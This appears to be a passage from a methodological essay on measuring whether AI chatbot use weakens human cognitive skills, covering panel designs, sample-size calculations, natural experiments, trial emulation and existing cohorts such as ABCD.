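A practical design would recruit people aged 10, 14, 18, 30 and 50 in 2027, retest them every two years, and add new samples of the same five ages each time. Following several age groups at once is called an accelerated longitudinal design, because it covers a long stretch of life in a few years. NCANDA, an American study of teenage drinking, uses this design to cover ages 12 to 32 with just over 800 people, according to the grants website GrantExec.

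People usually do better on a test they have taken before, which can hide a loss in ability. The fresh samples help measure this practice effect. In 2031 the original ten-year-olds are 14 and take the test for the third time, alongside new 14-year-olds who have never seen it. If the returning pupils score 0.15 SD higher, neither age nor the year of testing can explain the difference, so it must come from practice or from who dropped out.

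The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed nearly 12,000 American children since they were 9 or 10. Experts planning its next phase considered testing parents at the same intervals as their children, a suggestion recorded in the study's *Continuing the Arc of Development Meeting Summary* (2026). Parents have finished growing up, so if their scores improve, the cause is probably practice. This would work less well in a study of AI, because chatbot use may be weakening the parents' skills too.

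Dropout distorts a panel if the people who leave have changed differently from those who stay:

error = share who drop out × (change among stayers − change among leavers)

Suppose participants who leave the panel have lost 0.2 SD more than those who stay. If 20% leave, the panel understates the average loss by 0.04 SD, which is nearly as large as the effect the study is designed to detect. If 5% leave, the error is only 0.01 SD. The ABCD study has kept attrition that low, with 95% of its participants still enrolled after nine years and more than 7,000 who have never missed a visit.

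High retention takes staff. In the ABCD Study's *Compiled Responses to Request for Public Comments on ABCD* (2026), one respondent warns that remote testing isn't necessarily cheaper, because staff still have to follow up with people who don't log in. Another says lower-income participants have been the hardest to keep. If they also use AI differently from other participants, losing them would bias the results even if few people drop out overall.

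### What to test, and how

The study should center on supervised tests taken without AI. These tests should include anchor items, which are questions kept secret and repeated unchanged in every wave. They should cover basic abilities, such as recalling digits and solving abstract puzzles, and the skills that people hand over to AI, such as writing an argument or planning a calculation. Researchers should report each ability and skill separately, because a real loss in one skill can look like a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the test no longer measures the same thing in every wave.

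Keeping the anchors secret for ten years is hard. One precaution is to use a third of them only in the first and last waves. If those are just as hard in 2037 but the regularly used anchors have become easier, the regularly used ones have probably leaked.

Participants should also do a set of tasks with AI, but these should never include the anchor items, because typing them into a commercial chatbot would disclose them to the company that runs it. The unaided test should come first or on another day. People who have just lost access to a chatbot may give up sooner, as Liu and colleagues suspected, and their scores would then understate their ability.

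The assisted test needs a rule about which AI people use. If they use the newest model each time, scores will rise as models improve. If they always use the same 2027 model, any change in scores must come from the people, but by 2035 they may find that model awkward to use. Researchers can assign half of the sample to each condition and also give the tasks to the AI alone. If a person and a chatbot together score 80 and the chatbot alone scores 80, the person has added nothing to the score.

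A good study would also measure some abilities that AI use should not affect, such as reaction time, which can be tested by how fast someone presses a button when a light comes on. Suppose heavy users fall behind light users by 0.10 SD in writing and by 0.06 SD in reaction time. Letting a chatbot write essays is unlikely to slow reactions, so poor sleep or low motivation is a more likely cause of the reaction-time gap, and it may also explain about 0.06 SD of the writing gap. This assumes that the hidden cause harms both abilities equally, so several such checks are better than one. Digit recall would be a poor choice because the study is partly meant to test whether AI affects basic abilities.

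### Recording how people use AI

Hours of use are a poor measure of exposure. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) gives the example of two people who each call on AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument, and who get very different amounts of practice. The paper also distinguishes carrying out a step from deciding what to do next and when to stop. Someone can let AI do most of the work and still direct all of it, so a questionnaire should ask who chose the approach and who checked the result.

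Usage logs can correct errors in what people remember about their AI use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* used data from a parental monitoring app that recorded what 4- to 17-year-olds did. Most used chatbots for a few minutes a day at most, while a few spent over 40 minutes. But families who buy such an app may not be typical, and phone records miss homework that a child does on a laptop. Time in an app also doesn't show what the child asked for. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analysed what young people typed to chatbots, but this required a partnership with a company and raises privacy problems.

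Logging is also a burden. A researcher who led ABCD's pilot of phone tracking says in the public comments that young adults often change phones, lose them or run out of storage, and wants tracking to be optional. If only willing people install the logger, the study could use their logs to estimate how inaccurate everyone else's answers are likely to be.

Relying on self-reports alone would be risky, even in a study that people know and trust. The same researcher reports that among ABCD teenagers whose hair contained traces of cannabis, only 45% said they had used it. Pupils may also hide their chatbot use. If half of the variation in reported hours is random error, the estimated loss per hour will be about half the true loss, and researchers will need about twice as many people to detect it.

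### How many people to test

Statisticians usually want 80% power, meaning that if the change is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Measured in SD, the difference between two waves of *n* people each has a standard error of √(2/*n*). A result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For four studies in five to pass that mark, the true change *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

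*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 15.7/*d*²

| Change to detect | In IQ points | People per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 3 | 390 |
| 0.10 SD | 1.5 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.75 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.3 | 39,000 |

These figures apply to each age group separately and assume that researchers pick people individually. Testing 25 pupils in each school is much cheaper, but pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, from 6,300 to about 21,000.

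The formula also omits linking error. If anchor questions drift with an SD of 0.3, a study would need about 280 of them to detect a change of 0.05 SD, even if it tested everyone in the country. No one can answer that many questions in one sitting, but researchers can give each person a different selection. Choosing stable questions helps more. With 100 anchors that drift by only 0.1 SD, about 9,200 people per wave would be enough.

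Comparing heavy and light users within the same wave largely avoids this problem, because a question that has become harder for both groups leaves the difference between them unchanged. A panel also gains statistical power by comparing each person's scores over time. If scores two years apart correlate at 0.8, researchers need about 2,500 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 SD in how much the groups' scores change.

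The total of 5,000 assumes equal numbers of AI users and non-users, but non-users are becoming scarce. If they make up only 10% of the panel, it needs about 14,000 people, and at 5% it needs about 26,000. When non-users are that rare, they may also be unusual in other ways, such as having strict parents or no internet connection, and recruiting more of them wouldn't fix that.

Researchers can still compare users with non-users among younger children. In the monitoring-app data, according to Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*, 50.4% of 15- to 17-year-olds used AI chatbots on their phones, compared with 20.5% of 10- to 12-year-olds and 9.4% of 8- and 9-year-olds. A panel that recruits nine-year-olds soon could test most of them before they start using chatbots. Among older people, researchers will increasingly have to compare heavy users with light ones, which can't show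 any harm that both groups share.

### Finding differences that people didn't choose

Even a perfect panel doesn't solve the problem of self-selection, so researchers need something unrelated to people's ability that leads them to use AI or abstain from it.

Staggered access is the easiest design to arrange. A school district that plans to buy an AI tutor could draw lots to decide which schools get it this year and which next year, and researchers could compare the two groups with difference-in-differences. The main weakness is that pupils in the waiting schools can use a free chatbot at home, so the comparison would estimate the effect of the school's tutor rather than AI in general. The comparison would also end after a year, when the other schools got the tutor too.

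Bans can cut off a whole country at once, as when Italy suspended ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, analysed the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Compared with developers elsewhere in Europe, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. People in Italy also made more use of tools that bypass such blocks. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes another study of the ban, based on Italian firms' share prices.

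Both studies concern what people and firms achieve with AI or just after losing it. Developers may have recovered quickly because their old skills were intact or because they found a way around the ban. Either way, a month is too short to reveal a gradual change in ability. If AI costs people 0.1 SD over ten years and they regain it at the same rate, a month's ban would raise scores by less than 0.001 SD. Detecting that would take about 23 million people in each group. Outages are even less useful because they last only hours.

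Sibling comparisons like the Norwegian one can't isolate the effect of AI, because a younger brother who grew up with chatbots also had different teachers, a different curriculum and went through the pandemic at a different age. Comparing twins is better, because they reach each age in the same year. About 2,000 ABCD participants are twins or other multiples, or roughly 1,000 pairs. If only one twin uses AI heavily in a fifth of those pairs, and twins' scores correlate at 0.6, researchers could detect an effect of about 0.18 SD. They would still have to ask why the twins differ, since one may use AI more because they were already struggling with a subject such as algebra.

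Random assignment would keep existing differences between people who use AI and people who don't from biasing the result. Researchers can't forbid people to use AI for a year, but they can pay a random half of them to go without. Many people will ignore the offer in this kind of study, called an encouragement design. If the offer changes the behaviour of 30%, an effect of 0.05 SD on those people moves the group's average by only 0.015 SD. Detecting that difference would require about 70,000 people in each arm. Adjusting for a test score from before the experiment would reduce this to about 25,000, if that score correlates at 0.8 with the final score.

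The design is quite practical for detecting a larger effect on a single skill. If a year without AI improves unaided writing by 0.2 SD among those who give it up, about 1,600 people per arm would be enough with the earlier test. The estimate would apply only to people who give up AI because of the payment, probably those who needed it least. It would also be valid only if the payment affects writing solely through AI use. Someone paid to avoid chatbots might take her studies more seriously, and the estimate would wrongly include any resulting improvement as an effect of avoiding AI.

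### Imitating a trial with survey data

When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can use target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, then follow its rules as closely as they can using data on people who made their own choices. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* shows the usual protocol, which specifies who is eligible, which behaviours the trial compares, how people are assigned to them, the outcome, the follow-up, the exact contrast and the analysis. The main benefit is that researchers must choose a starting point and make the groups alike using only what they knew about people by then.

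Roy Perlis and colleagues have used the method to study AI and depression. HealthDay's *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms* (2026) reports that their earlier survey included 20,847 American adults, 10.3% of whom used AI at least daily. More frequent users had modestly more depressive symptoms. But each person answered only once, and *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* acknowledges that depression could equally have led people to use AI.

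Perlis, Gunning and colleagues then followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). Those who used AI several times a week at the start ended up 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms than similar people who used it less, with an uncertainty range of −0.94 to 0.59. The researchers suggest that confounding may have produced the earlier association, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*.

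A study of cognitive ability could copy the approach, with some changes:

| Part of the protocol | Perlis and colleagues | A version for unaided writing |
|---|---|---|
| People | US adults in a national online survey | Pupils aged 10 to 12 who haven't yet used AI for schoolwork |
| Comparison | Using AI several times a week, or less often | Starting to draft with AI most weeks, or not starting |
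| Starting point | The first survey, however long people had used AI | The month each pupil starts, with a similar non-starter for comparison |
| Outcome | A questionnaire about symptoms | A supervised essay without AI |
| Follow-up | Less than seven months | Two years or more |

The most important design choice is when to start measuring. Perlis and colleagues compared people who already used AI often with people who didn't, whereas a trial would have followed both groups from the day one of them began using it. If AI had made someone more depressed in the year before the survey, her first score would already include the harm and she would show no further change. Anyone it had harmed badly might have quit and joined the comparison group. A study that recruited existing users could miss a decline in writing skill for the same reasons.

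Dropout was also severe, with only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey (16.3%) returning. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them remained. By the dropout formula, if people who dropped out had changed by 0.2 SD more than those who stayed, the result would shift by 0.17 SD. The margin of error was about 0.13 SD in either direction, assuming symptom scores had an SD of about 6 points. This is precise enough to make a large average effect within a few months unlikely, but a cognitive study with the same precision would miss a loss of 0.05 SD.

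Unmeasured confounders remain a problem, but controlling for a child's earlier test scores helps because they capture much of what makes her likely to do well or badly later. Two or three scores from before she first uses AI would also show whether her scores were already falling.

### What existing studies can contribute

A new panel study can't test people as they were in 2021, so studies that began before ChatGPT are valuable even though nobody designed them for this purpose.

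| Source | Scores from before ChatGPT | Record of AI use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, United States | Basic abilities and mental arithmetic | Phone logs from some waves could show chatbot apps | Everyone was born within about four years |
| SHARE, Europeans aged 50 and over | Recall, verbal fluency and arithmetic since 2004 | Not among its main topics | Participants left school long ago |
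| Nordic conscript tests | Decades of scores | None in the tests | Several tests are changing |
| PISA | Since 2000 | Since 2025 | Different pupils each round |
| Survey of Adult Skills | Two cycles | None in the last cycle | About ten years between cycles |
| The Chinese county | School exam marks | Pupils' recollections in 2025 | No tests of basic abilities |

ABCD is the strongest candidate for basic abilities. Its participants were about 13 to 17 when ChatGPT came out. Between 2020 and 2022, they took the NIH Toolbox, a set of short cognitive tests from the US National Institutes of Health (*Propensity score modeling of adolescent e-cigarette use and cognitive performance*). ABCD also gave a timed test of mental arithmetic, a skill that people readily offload, at the three-year follow-up (*ABCD Youth Protocol Summary*, 2024) and the five-year follow-up (*ABCD Youth Protocol Summary*,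 2023).

The study will probably continue. NIH's *Limited Competition for the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development -Extended (ABCD-E) Study*, a June 2026 call for applications, offers up to $223 million to follow the participants for five more years from 2027. That is about $3,700 per person per year, but it includes brain scans that a study tracking AI use could do without. The call's objectives list screen use as an influence on development but don't mention AI. Adding a few questions about AI use would be a cheap improvement.

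The ABCD Study has measured technology use with phone-app logs and a screen-time questionnaire, both included in its *Novel Technologies* tables. According to *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a recent analysis of ABCD data, the study captures how long young people spend on each medium but not what they see there. Measuring AI use this way would not distinguish asking for a hint from asking for the answer.

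The tests may also become too easy. Experts at the planning meeting warned that scores on the NIH Toolbox may vary little among healthy young adults, which would make a small decline hard to detect. Harder tests would help, but dropping the old ones would prevent comparison with scores from before ChatGPT. The meeting summary mentions giving both versions together for a while. Even then, if a tenth of ABCD's 11,300 remaining participants hardly use AI, and scores several years apart correlate at 0.5, the smallest difference the study could detect would be about 0.09 SD.

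SHARE, the retirement survey behind the results on older Europeans, is useful because its participants learned to write and calculate long before chatbots, so a failure to learn those skills can't explain any decline. But Andrzejewski and colleagues could check for drift, by testing measurement invariance, in only one of its tests, in which people start at 100 and subtract seven five times in a row.

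Conscript registers cover more people than most panels, and officials can link conscripts to their school records and siblings. The registers lack data on AI use, which a two-minute questionnaire on the day of the cognitive test could add. The armed forces would have to make clear that the answers don't affect selection, or 18-year-olds may give the answers they think the army wants.

### Tracking "cognitive stunting"

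The Brookings Institution commentary *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes monitoring children's thinking much as paediatricians monitor their height. It uses "cognitive stunting" for the risk that children who rely on AI never develop certain thinking skills, and rejects "cognitive decline" because children are still building these skills. American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with age-based norms since 1977, and they treat slow growth as a reason to investigate, not as a diagnosis. The commentary suggests that Congress look into a similar system for cognition, and asks whether the NIH Toolbox and ABCD would be good enough for it.

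Skills that children never develop do call for regular tracking, as proposed, but the comparison with height fails because of how cognitive tests are normed. A centimetre is the same length in every decade, so an old growth chart still works. If the Toolbox's developers re-norm it in 2030, when most children use AI, a loss that all children share will no longer show up in the normed scores.

Researchers would therefore have to keep norms from before ChatGPT, which are already hard to find for teenagers. Nora Volkow, the official who conceived the ABCD Study, wanted it to produce growth curves for the adolescent brain, according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026). Its youngest participants were 13 when ChatGPT came out, so those curves are free of AI only up to about that age.

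Screening individual children would also reveal little about AI's effects. Suppose doctors flag the lowest 5% by the old norms, and AI then lowers every child's score by 0.1 SD. The share flagged rises to 6.1%. Of every 61 children flagged, 50 would have been flagged without AI, and no test could identify the other 11. Parents of flagged children would hear that their child's mind was "stunted" when the cause of the low score might be poor sleep or nothing at all.

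The name presupposes that development has slowed. Brookings bases its concern partly on a survey in which AI users had lower critical-thinking scores and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither kind of study can show that a child's development has slowed. The Toolbox may also measure the wrong abilities. It concentrates on capacities such as memory and attention, but if the argument from practice is right, losses would appear in writing and analysis. The commentary also raises this possibility and the question of whether to develop a new measure.

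A regular sample survey would achieve most of the proposal's aims. With good anchors, testing about 6,300 children of each age would detect a fall of 0.05 SD in the average score without labelling any child.

### Reading the results

The full design would produce unaided and assisted scores, control test results, logs of AI use, and measurements of change in the same people over time. Together, these are more informative than any one alone.

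| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Heavy users lose the skills they hand to AI, while their basic abilities and control tests hold steady | Lack of practice has weakened particular skills |
| The same pattern, but the skills return after a few hours of practice | People are rusty, and the loss matters mainly in emergencies |
| Each new cohort of 18-year-olds writes worse, but no adult declines | Young people are not acquiring the skill |
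| Heavy users scored lower before they started using AI, and the gap hasn't grown | Weaker performers choose AI, which has done them no measurable harm |
| Heavy and light users decline equally | Something else changed, or AI changed schools and jobs for everyone |
| Every score falls, including reaction time | Lower effort, poorer health or a change in who takes part |
| Basic abilities fall among heavy users but control tests don't, and people paid to give up AI improve | AI use lowers basic abilities, contrary to the argument from practice |
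| Unaided scores fall, while people with AI increasingly outperform the AI alone | People have exchanged one skill for another |
| Unaided scores fall, and people with AI do no better than the AI alone | The tool has improved and its users contribute little |
| Scores hold on the regular anchors but fall on those kept in reserve | Leaked questions are hiding a loss |
| Nothing changes, with a margin of error below 0.05 SD | Any average effect is small, though gains and losses may be cancelling out |
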